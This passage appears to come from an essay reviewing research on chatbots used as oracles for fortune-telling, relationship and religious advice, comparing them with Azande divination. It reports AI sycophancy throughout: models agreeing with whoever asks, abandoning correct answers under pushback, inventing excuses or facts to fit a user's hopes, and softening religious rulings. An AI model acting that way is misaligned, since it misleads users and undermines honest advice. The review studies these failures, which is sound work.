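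Chatbot users may be harsher because they can send exactly the same words twice, which makes it hard to blame a conflicting answer on a change in the question. They also have another explanation for a failed reading, because it is widely known that chatbots make things up. Even so, they may lose faith in the chatbot without doubting divination itself. One disappointed user noted that DeepSeek's first reading was close to a human diviner's and its second was the complete opposite. The user treated the human reading as the standard and counted the contradiction only against DeepSeek.

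### When people give up on a machine

Older research suggests that people would quickly abandon a chatbot after seeing it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in a statistical algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their reward to the algorithm's future predictions or to a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. A fortune-telling user who reacted the same way would drop DeepSeek after a wrong prediction about a phone call but forgive a human diviner for the same error.

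Studies of chatbots show more mixed results. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how hallucinations, a chatbot's confident false statements, had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. One participant had become a bit suspicious but added, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less." These answers are self-reported, and some participants lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. The source of a correction may also matter. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot kept its credibility when it corrected its own mistake, but not when a web page or another chatbot did.

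The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) help explain the difference. People relied heavily on a model's advice from the first trial, before they had seen how well it performed. When people got no feedback on whether the advice was right, it still changed their answers in the final trials 89% of the time if they had been unsure at the start, and 44% of the time if they had been confident. Reliance fell to about chance (21%) only among people who were already very confident in their own answer and also learned that the model was consistently unhelpful.

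After feedback, people in these experiments adjusted their reliance on a model more than their reliance on human advisers, which is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding. Trust in a chatbot may start high and still fall faster than trust in a person once users see its errors.

In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Rewording a prompt gives a chatbot user a similar sense of control over the result, though no one seems to have tested whether it has the same effect in fortune-telling.

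People should therefore be quickest to abandon a chatbot when they soon learn the right answer, already had a firm opinion and can't adjust the output. They should be more likely to keep trusting it when the outcome is distant or vague, they had no idea of the answer beforehand and they can always try another prompt. A woman asking whether her former partner still thinks about her is in this second position. The complaints on Xiaohongshu fit this account fairly well, since they mostly concern a date that had passed, a birth chart the user knew how to calculate, a fact about the user's own past, or two answers the user could compare.

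## How sycophancy adds to the loop

When the Azande poisoned a fowl, the questioner's hopes did not affect whether it lived or died, unless the operator tampered with the dose. In *Why divination?*, Boyer argues that this detachment makes an oracle more persuasive than a neighbour. He argues that it matters most when an answer will help some people and hurt others, as when a village has to decide who caused a misfortune. Most people can then agree on the oracle's version of events without losing much themselves.

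People often ask chatbots questions of this kind, such as who was in the wrong in a quarrel. A chatbot isn't related to either side, so it can seem as impartial as an oracle's fowl, but it works from the user's account. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots seem objective because the technology is so sophisticated. This impression could have the same effect as the detachment Boyer describes, even though users are shaping the answers themselves.

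Everyone in Boyer's village hears the same verdict, whereas two people who have quarrelled can each ask a chatbot in private, and each may come away thinking that an impartial judge has blamed the other. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a more trivial example. If someone asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it's just them, it will probably agree that they are, as it would if asked the same thing about films getting shorter.

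### How human ratings can reward agreement

Training on human ratings can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency. People choose between pairs of replies, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to score replies so that the scores predict those choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot so its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for departing too far from how it wrote before.

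Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The standard formula then scores the agreeable reply higher by the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing it, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, so a chatbot that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward.

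Real training seldom gets this far, and people also reward replies for being clear and correct. If a chatbot agrees that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1076, a rater can look up the date and mark the reply down. But a rater can't look up whether a stranger's sister was rude at a wedding. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that because personal questions have no correct answer to compare with, neither users nor developers can easily tell whether a particular reply is sycophantic. In their experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than critical ones. The researchers add that developers have little commercial reason to discourage sycophancy, because it brings users back.

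### How often it happens

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is one of the largest counts from real use. The company sampled 1 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. After keeping one conversation per user, it found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. In some of these, the user objected to what the model had just said, which is called pushback.

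| Conversations | Share with sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| With pushback | 18% |
| Without pushback | 9% |

The rounded figures are slightly inconsistent, since a mixture of 18% and 9% should average more than 9%, so they are best read as approximate.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded Claude on whether it was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number of the grades by hand. A grader trained similarly to the chatbot may share its faults, so the true rates could be higher. The figure for spirituality is especially hard to interpret, because people disagree about how far a tactful listener should go along with someone else's beliefs. The study left out general requests for information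 or opinions, so it probably missed many plain requests for a forecast, such as "Will he call?"

Anthropic believes Claude gives way under pressure, which would explain why its rate of sycophancy is twice as high after pushback. But some of the gap may come from the grading, because one criterion was whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and it could fail that only in conversations where someone challenged it.

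Pushback explains very little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users objected in 21% of those conversations and in 15% of the others. If pushback adds 9 percentage points to the chance of a sycophantic reply, six more objections per hundred conversations would raise the rate by only about half a point, while the gap between relationships and all guidance is 16 points. A more likely cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude gets only one side of the story. It sometimes agreed outright that a partner was in the wrong, or helped users find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

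An earlier test of 11 models produced a much higher figure. Cheng and colleagues gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every case. The models had to choose one of two verdicts, and on average they cleared the writer 51% of the time, which is about what random guessing would produce. Because the writer was at fault in every post, this result alone can't distinguish a bias towards the writer from poor judgment. Open-ended requests for advice gave better evidence of bias. The models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers did, counting only replies that took a clear position.

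The two studies used different models, questions and definitions, so the difference between 51% and 9% doesn't measure progress. Cheng and colleagues also chose conflicts in which agreeing with the user was wrong, while many of the people who asked Claude for guidance may have had sensible plans.

### What a chatbot says when its answer was wrong

Suppose the woman whose former partner was supposed to call by Friday tells the chatbot on Saturday that he didn't. A sycophantic chatbot might apologise and admit the reading was wrong. It might then offer a reason, for instance that her chart showed his wish to get in touch rather than the call itself, or that the reading needed his hour of birth as well as hers. It might also give her a new reading in which he makes contact "when he is ready".

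She now has a secondary explanation, like the reasons the Azande gave for a failed test, and a new prediction, this time without a date. The Azande had to work out for themselves why the poison benge had failed, but the chatbot gave her an explanation. Human fortune-tellers can also defend their forecasts, but a client may suspect that they are protecting their income. A chatbot can write its own excuse in seconds, fit it to everything the user has told it, and seem to have nothing to gain.

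Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots respond to failed predictions in this way. Researchers have better evidence that chatbots give in when users disagree. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, in which models answering medical and mathematical questions changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. They also cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

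Newer models still did this in 2026. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth when the user objected. A later model, Opus 4.7, said that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That answer used more of the evidence, and the user could check it by scrolling up.

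A chatbot should give way when the user is right, for example about a miscalculated birth chart. But a user often can't tell whether it changed its answer because of the argument or merely because somebody objected. A user in Li and colleagues' collection pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, which rejected all of it. The user then gave Gemini's criticism to DeepSeek, which admitted that it had overlooked several things and adopted Gemini's view. The user concluded that Gemini knew slightly more. That might be true, but DeepSeek could have conceded just as readily to criticism that made no sense, which the user could have tested by making some up.

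These reversals also give a reason to distrust chatbots' explanations of their own errors. When a model abandons a correct answer and says it made a mistake, the explanation is false because there was no mistake. Wang and colleagues traced the agreement to the later stages of the model's computation, where the user's stated opinion overrode facts the model had learned. A model that then said it had misread the question would also be wrong about the cause.

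If the birth chart contained no information about Friday's phone call, a chatbot can't correctly explain the failed fortune as a sound reading that went wrong at a particular step. The woman can still check whether the chatbot miscalculated her chart, but not whether her former partner wanted to call and "blocked energy" prevented him.

If a chatbot would produce some reason after any failure, its reason gives her no evidence that anything went wrong with this consultation. She could test the chatbot much as the Azande tested suspect poison with a question about spearing the moon. In a new chat, she could say that a prediction that came true had failed, and ask why. If the chatbot explains the imaginary failure just as fluently, she has very little reason to believe its explanation of the real one.

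Sycophancy can also weaken belief in the oracle. If the woman writes that a birth chart obviously can't show who will phone her, the same chatbot may agree and explain why astrology doesn't work. It tends to support whichever opinion she expresses, so it can reinforce her doubts as well as her belief.

### Advice in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments on the effects of sycophantic advice. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic chatbot than with the critical one.

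| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The effects on people's own conflicts were smaller but still substantial. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sycophantic chatbot left people about one point more convinced that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the damage. Its replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain this. The effect did not depend on personality or attitude to AI.

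Participants also described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair and unbiased about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. This fits Boyer's argument about detachment, because it suggests that advice can seem independent of the asker's wishes even when it follows them closely.

An important weakness of the second experiment is that it compared support with condemnation, not with a neutral response. The researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in results may exist because this chatbot made people doubt themselves, even when they had behaved reasonably.

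Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that presented several points of view without taking sides. In a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict any more, or consider that person's perspective any less, than one with the neutral chatbot. People can feel more justified without blaming somebody else more, so these results and the earlier ones could both be right. But the effect of ordinary flattery on a quarrel is probably smaller than the earlier experiments suggest.

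### Three weeks of agreement

People consult an oracle repeatedly, so the effects that matter may be those of repeated conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, randomly assigning each to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Every other day, those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it, such as a relationship, a career decision or a habit. The software cleared the chat history between conversations, so the chatbot had no record of earlier ones.

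People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice, but they were no more certain of their views. In a separate experiment with 391 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people more confident and clearer about what to do next than a conversation with a neutral one. The effect on certainty may depend on how researchers word the question or how soon they ask it.

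The clearest changes were in how participants related to other people. Participants in every group preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Participants in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. A friend who remembers the oracle's failed predictions can point them out, so a person who stops asking friends may lose one of the few checks on the oracle.

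In their study of oracle-style use, Cheng and colleagues analysed the 95,405 messages that 1,015 people sent to the three chatbots in this trial. If a chatbot's agreement gradually trains people to ask for verdicts, oracle-style messages should have been most common with the sycophantic chatbot and increased fastest there.

| Chatbot | Oracle-style share of messages |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% |
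| Challenging | 5.5% |
| Balanced (neutral) | 4.4% |

Requests for a verdict were as common with the challenging chatbot as with the sycophantic one. People may be more likely to ask for a chatbot's opinion when it takes any side. The gap between these two and the third chatbot was small. The average person sent about 94 messages, so one percentage point amounts to roughly one extra request in three weeks. The trend over time did not differ between the three chatbots (p = 0.99). The trial does not support the idea that flattery makes people increasingly dependent on verdicts, although three weeks without stored memory may be too short and too artificial to rule it out.

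Sycophancy may therefore sustain oracle use mainly by making the conversations pleasant. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, who tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. People who can compare several chatbots may notice this difference in objectivity, which participants in the 2025 experiments apparently missed because they used only one.

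### How a rational user could be misled

Sycophancy could lead someone to a false belief even if she reasons perfectly from what the chatbot tells her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a computer simulation they built to study how some users become convinced of outlandish ideas during long chats.

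The simulated user starts out 50% sure that a claim is true. In each round she states an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the claim is true, she says it is true 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. In an impartial reply, it reports one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, even if it has to make something up. She assumes that every reply is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

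Each reported fact multiplies her odds for the answer it supports by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). She therefore becomes more than 99% sure of the wrong answer once she has heard twelve more facts for it than for the right one. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds.

An impartial chatbot almost never misled the user. One that was always sycophantic did so in half of all conversations, because it amplified whichever opinion the user expressed early on. Once a first supportive reply has raised the user's belief to 60%, the user is more likely to repeat that opinion and so to hear more support for it. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

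Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts made these spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to report. Suppose a user in the model is almost convinced of the false answer and keeps repeating it. An impartial chatbot's facts will support her 40% of the time, which is too seldom to keep her convinced. If a sycophantic chatbot can choose between two true facts, at least one will support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), which is often enough to keep strengthening her false belief.

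Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She uses its replies to work out how sycophantic it is while trying to answer her original question. The table compares how often each kind of user becomes convinced of something false.

| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | Rises with sycophancy, up to 50% of conversations | Much lower, but above the impartial rate when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
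| Chatbot reports only true facts | Lower, but still rises with sycophancy | Lower again, but above the impartial rate once 20% of replies are sycophantic |

A moderately sycophantic chatbot misled the informed user more often than an extremely sycophantic one that could invent facts, because she soon noticed when a chatbot agreed with everything. She was also worse at detecting sycophancy in a chatbot that used only true facts, probably because the replies contain less evidence of it when the chatbot only selects which facts to report. A warning such as "this chatbot may tell you what you want to hear" would therefore help, but would not fully protect even an ideal reasoner.

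The simulation depends on the strong assumptions that the user learns about the question only from the chatbot and takes each reply as a separate new fact. A real user has other sources and may notice that a chatbot is repeating itself. It is also unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are in the model's terms. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate 50% to 70% of replies, based on the study by Fanous and colleagues, whereas Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations. These figures measure different things, so neither can simply be put into the simulation to predict how many people will be misled.

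Batista and Griffiths reach a related conclusion mathematically, for a chatbot that produces evidence as if the user's guess were true. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that her former partner misses her, and that signs of it appear 60% of the time if he does and 40% of the time if he doesn't. If she chooses which guess to tell the chatbot in proportion to her belief, it produces a sign 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A sign raises her belief to 69%, and its absence lowers it to 50%. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 60%, where she started. With any number of possible answers, her belief still stays the same on average, because the evidence comes from her own beliefs. But someone who stays with one guess will hear more and more evidence for it and become more certain without getting closer to the truth.

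They tested this with a number puzzle, in which 557 people had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that followed the rule.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
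|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions about sequences, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from seeing 8-10-12, but would have to reconsider after seeing 2-8-14. The chatbot with no special instructions was no more helpful than the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount.

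This may not have been sycophancy in the usual sense. After 2-4-6, a sequence such as 8-10-12 is an obvious next example, and a chatbot might choose it without any tendency to please. The chatbot that praised people did no worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the flattery. Of the people given random sequences, 16% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so those who stayed in the random-sequence group may have been better at puzzles.

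The same thing could happen in a birth-chart reading without any flattery. A chart has many features, and a chatbot that mentions only those that fit a user's hopes is giving her the equivalent of 8-10-12. But neither the simulation nor the puzzle includes anything like a missed phone call. When a prediction has a date, the user eventually sees evidence that the chatbot did not select, which should slow the growth of a false belief.

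## What the answers do to life decisions and spiritual beliefs

A reading can affect someone's life before anyone knows whether it was right. A woman who believes a reading that her former partner will call by Friday may turn down a date on Thursday. Lin and colleagues looked for such effects by interviewing 20 people in China who already used chatbots for fortune-telling, 15 women and five men aged 20 to 43. Each described past readings, then asked a chatbot, usually DeepSeek, about something that mattered to them at the time.

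### Small changes of mind

Seventeen of the 20 asked for a prediction, for example whether a research paper would be accepted, and rated their confidence in the outcome from 0 to 100% before and after the reading. Five gave the same rating both times, 11 became more confident and one became less confident. The average change was 9.5 points across all 17 people, or 13.5 points among the 12 who moved. (The text of the paper gives the lower figure for the people who moved, but its table of individual ratings shows that the figure includes the five who didn't.)

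Confidence rose for 11 of the 12 people whose confidence changed. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, 11 or more would have risen only about 0.3% of the time. The readings tended to be encouraging. The chatbot might mention a setback, then say that things would soon improve. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 noticed it fitting its answers to their tone and expectations. At least eight of the 11 people whose confidence rose must have been among them, so recognizing flattery doesn't seem to cancel its effect.

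However, the study had no control group. Spending an hour telling an interviewer about one's hopes might raise confidence even without a reading, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until the next day.

Interviewees said they based decisions mainly on their own judgment, their finances and their family's needs. When a reading affected a decision, it usually changed the timing. A 23-year-old technology worker was strongly considering leaving her job when a chatbot advised her not to quit in 2025. The advice matched worries she already had, and she stayed. A student postponed a competition, and a self-employed woman suspended her investments. Another woman took the advice "pay attention to your kidneys" as a reason to go to bed earlier.

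Lin and colleagues conclude that readings reinforce what people are already inclined to do. That is plausible but hard to test on someone who is torn. The technology worker wanted to leave and was also worried about leaving, so either answer would have matched one of her inclinations. She can't know what she would have done without the reading. The effect may also be larger than the word "timing" suggests, because someone who leaves a job a year later can lose a year of better pay or miss a vacancy that won't come up again.

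### How many people act on a chatbot's advice

A much larger experiment, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people do what a chatbot suggests. Its 2,302 participants were chosen to represent the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their own health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned for a second session and reported whether they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

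Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised an already high rate by 16 percentage points. These figures are self-reported, so some people may have counted a very small step as following the advice or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

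People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that another model classed as high-stakes, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. Giving GPT-4o personal details about the user raised the proportion who followed advice only slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, but many chatbots now store far more about their users than GPT-4o was given in this trial.

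Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, whereas Lin and colleagues' interviewees mostly acted on readings that matched their own views. The kind of advice may explain the difference, since a practical suggestion can be surprising and still make sense once explained. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Believers in astrology, unlike sceptics, consider a birth chart a good justification, so the two groups might respond very differently to the same reading.

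Luettgau and colleagues found no link between a model's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. When they split sycophancy into parts, flattery was linked to following the advice more often. They had not planned this analysis, and testing several parts can turn up a link by chance.

Getting advice on a problem didn't make people feel better than chatting about hobbies did. Those who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being immediately afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the second session. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who ignored it, but this was also true among those given only hobby tips. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. About 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, whichever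 conversation they had.

Every group in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one. A filter also removed harmful replies, and each person had only one conversation. Repeated conversations may have a different effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional matters with an AI for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

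### What an inaccurate oracle might be good for

An oracle could help people even if its answers are no better than chance. Leeson (2014) makes the most precise argument for this in *Oracles*. He imagines two neighbours who keep offending each other. One boasts and the other never pays a compliment, and each thinks the other owes him an apology. Each can apologize or stand firm. Leeson describes the results with algebra, and the table gives one set of numbers that meets his conditions.

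| | Neighbour B stands firm | Neighbour B apologizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour A stands firm** | Both get −2 | A gets 4, B gets 0 |
| **Neighbour A apologizes** | A gets 0, B gets 4 | Both get 2 |

Each man would rather stand firm if the other is going to apologize, and apologize if the other is going to stand firm, but neither knows what the other will do. If *y* is the gain from receiving a one-sided apology and *x* is the negative result when both stand firm, the stable outcome is for each to stand firm at random with probability *y*/(*y* − 2*x*). With these numbers that is 50%, so a quarter of the time both stand firm and the quarrel gets worse. Each man's average result is 1.

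If they instead ask a random oracle which of them is right, and both hear the answer, the man declared wrong apologizes. The quarrel then always ends, and each man's average result rises to 2. Neither gains by disobeying, because the man declared wrong would get −2 instead of 0 if he refused to apologize, and the other would get 2 instead of 4 if he apologized too.

The neighbours in Leeson's account believe that their oracle is infallible, which supports Hong's argument that the social benefits of divination depend on people thinking it might be right. The arithmetic only requires each man to expect the other to obey the result, and two men who had agreed to toss a coin might expect that too. But a coin toss gives a proud man no reason to think he was in the wrong, so he may refuse to apologize.

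The scheme also needs both neighbours to accept a single answer. If each privately asks a chatbot that sides with whoever is asking, both will stand firm and get −2, which is worse than the 1 they would average with no oracle. This is the extreme case. Ibrahim and colleagues found no more blame after one sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. But even a mild bias towards the person asking works against the benefit Leeson describes.

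An oracle might also help someone who can't make up her mind. The economist Steven Levitt tested this with coin tosses in *Heads or Tails* (2021), a large experiment with people struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. People whose toss came up in favor of a change were more likely to make one. Six months later they also reported being happier than those whose toss came up against it, and this effect doesn't depend on anyone believing that a coin is accurate.

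Levitt took the result as a sign that people may be too cautious about major changes. A coin toss comes out in favor of change half the time, however worried the person is. A chatbot that responds to a hesitant user's worries may recommend against change more often, as it did for the technology worker. If Levitt is right, that advice would reinforce people's excessive caution.

A coin toss can also reveal a preference, because someone who is disappointed when the coin lands on "stay" learns that she wants to go. A chatbot that has already inferred what she hopes to hear is less likely to disappoint her. If it does give an unwelcome answer and she rewords the question, her rewording is just as revealing, provided she notices it.

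A comforting answer relieves anxiety at once, and flattery undermines this benefit less than the others. Five of Lin and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of help. One, who had been miserable at work, said office politics drained her less after a chatbot suggested treating her job as an "observation game". The suggestion was useful whether or not anything in her birth chart supported it.

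Comfort that rests on a forecast is riskier because the person may act on the forecast. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Tan and colleagues, which found that favourable fortunes made men take more financial risks. They also cite two case reports of people who became addicted to consulting fortune-tellers. Some readings cause anxiety instead of relieving it. One woman posted that an AI had predicted her divorce and asked what she should do. The British trial suggests that a chat about hobbies is a safer source of comfort, since it left people feeling at least as good and gave them no forecast to worry about.

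### Religious answers that users like and scholars don't

No later event can show that a chatbot was wrong about whether God has forgiven someone, but a religious tradition can still provide a check, because an answer may misquote a prayer or misstate what the tradition teaches. *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance* (Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to ChatGPT's answers to 60 questions from Muslim Americans. The people who asked the questions and four experts in Islamic scholarship judged the answers separately.

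The experts later sorted the questions into three groups. Neutral questions were requests for information, such as whether Islam forbids belief in horoscopes. Taboo questions were about embarrassing subjects. Vulnerable questions expressed distress or had serious personal consequences, as when someone with incontinence asked whether God could still love them.

| Type of question | Users who said the answer needed improvement | Answers that at least two experts said needed improvement | Accuracy rating from experts |
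|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 37% | 42% | 92% |
| Taboo | 33% | 78% | 71% |
| Vulnerable | 26% | 87% | 53% |

As questions became more personal, users found fewer faults in the answers and experts found more. One reason may be that the answers were comforting. A woman who asked whether she had to wear a hijab got an answer that stressed personal choice, and wrote that it "was so comforting to hear". An expert said the answer had been "watered down" to avoid telling her that scholars have traditionally considered the hijab an obligation. Anthropic found that 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality contained sycophantic replies, which is consistent with this explanation, although its grader did not check the replies against any religious tradition.

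One user asked how to perform *istikhara*, a prayer for God's guidance before a decision. ChatGPT supplied the Arabic words, and the user was pleased to have something to recite. An expert noticed that the text switched between two traditional versions mid-sentence. The user could live with the resulting decision for years without learning of the mistake.

Another user had learned to wash seven times after touching a dog's saliva, but ChatGPT recommended washing once and repeating the ablutions that Muslims perform before prayer. The user concluded, "I think my information before must have been wrong." Several experts said the user's original belief was closer to the established rulings than ChatGPT's advice.

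The percentages are rough because there were only 60 questions. The 26% in the bottom row, for example, is six people out of 23. The experts also judged the answers by traditional scholarship, which not every Muslim accepts as the final authority. Someone who considers the hijab a personal choice could reasonably prefer ChatGPT's answer to the expert's, although this kind of disagreement doesn't excuse a garbled prayer.

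Alam and colleagues then tested whether distress in the question made the answers worse. They took 264 questions from the discussion site Reddit, rewrote the sensitive ones in neutral language and had another model, GPT-5, answer both versions. A language model used as a judge rated 81% of the answers to the original versions as needing improvement, compared with 68% after rewriting. Distress therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but most remained after the rewriting.

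The 60 questions came from an earlier study, *Blind Faith?* (2025), which compared ChatGPT's answers with those of scholars. According to *Blind Faith*, a summary by the AI company OwnYourAI, Muslim users said they distrusted AI for religious guidance but overwhelmingly preferred its answers when they didn't know who had written them. A person's stated distrust may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will react to a particular answer.

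### Biases that have nothing to do with flattery

Chatbots can also favour one religion over another. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask 20 models for advice about converting between religions, in both directions, for 182 pairings. On average, the models encouraged people to join Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism and discouraged them from leaving. They did the reverse for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses.

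Someone who asks about one conversion sees only one side of this pattern, and nothing that happens after the conversion will reveal it. But she can ask the same model about the opposite conversion and compare the tone of the two answers. This is a better test than repeating the original question, because a consistently biased model will give similar answers each time.

Other chatbot answers leave religion out. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) cites the computer scientist David Wingate, who said that AI systems refer users with problems to relatives, friends, therapists and the like, but not to clergy. A religious user who follows such advice may never speak to clergy, who are best placed to notice a misquoted prayer.

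Religious people may also be more open to a chatbot's advice in general. In the British trial, religious believers were more likely than others to say they had followed it. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) links religiosity to openness to moral advice from AI, and attributes this mainly to religious people seeking guidance from many sources. Duke Fuqua's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes experiments in which thinking about God made people less averse to an AI's recommendations. The researchers attribute this effect to awe making people feel small and fallible.

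These explanations have different implications, because someone who asks a chatbot, a priest and two friends can compare their opinions, while someone who defers to a chatbot because she feels small lacks that protection. The British trial can't distinguish between the explanations, because it recorded only whether people said they had followed the advice.

### Treating a chatbot as a god

Some chatbots speak as religious figures. In 2023, users could put questions to an AI Jesus or one of several AI Krishnas. Keane and Shapiro (2023), in *Deus ex machina*, call these programs "godbots". Keane, an anthropologist, and Shapiro, a law professor, argue that people tend to see something divine in a source of answers, especially one that has no body and appears to know everything. They compare this with divination on the Indonesian island of Sumba, where traditionalists read animal entrails for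 answers to troubling moral or political questions. The Sumbanese don't try to explain how this works, and Keane and Shapiro suspect that the mystery is part of its power.

Keane and Shapiro worry that swindlers or extremists could use godbots to control what a god appears to say, and they report that some Krishna bots had already approved of killing unbelievers. They also worry that even a well-meant godbot could lead people to hand over moral decisions they should make themselves. In a later University of Michigan interview, *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, Keane adds that people who give AI moral authority may find that it is only a mirror.

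The first worry needs little more evidence, since whoever runs such a program can change its instructions. The second is a claim about how users behave, and Keane and Shapiro support it mainly by analogy. *A Human Centered Evaluation of AI Generated Guidance*, a Saudi survey of 572 people, found moderate use of AI for religious guidance, low trust and frequent checking of the answers. That doesn't look like surrender, but the preference for AI answers in *Blind Faith?* is a reason not to rely too heavily on people's reports of their own trust.

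Such ordinary use includes asking about fasting, looking for a suitable prayer or talking through a doubt. The answers may be wrong or too soothing, but these studies contain no evidence that people who ask such questions lose touch with reality.

### Spiritual beliefs in cases of delusion

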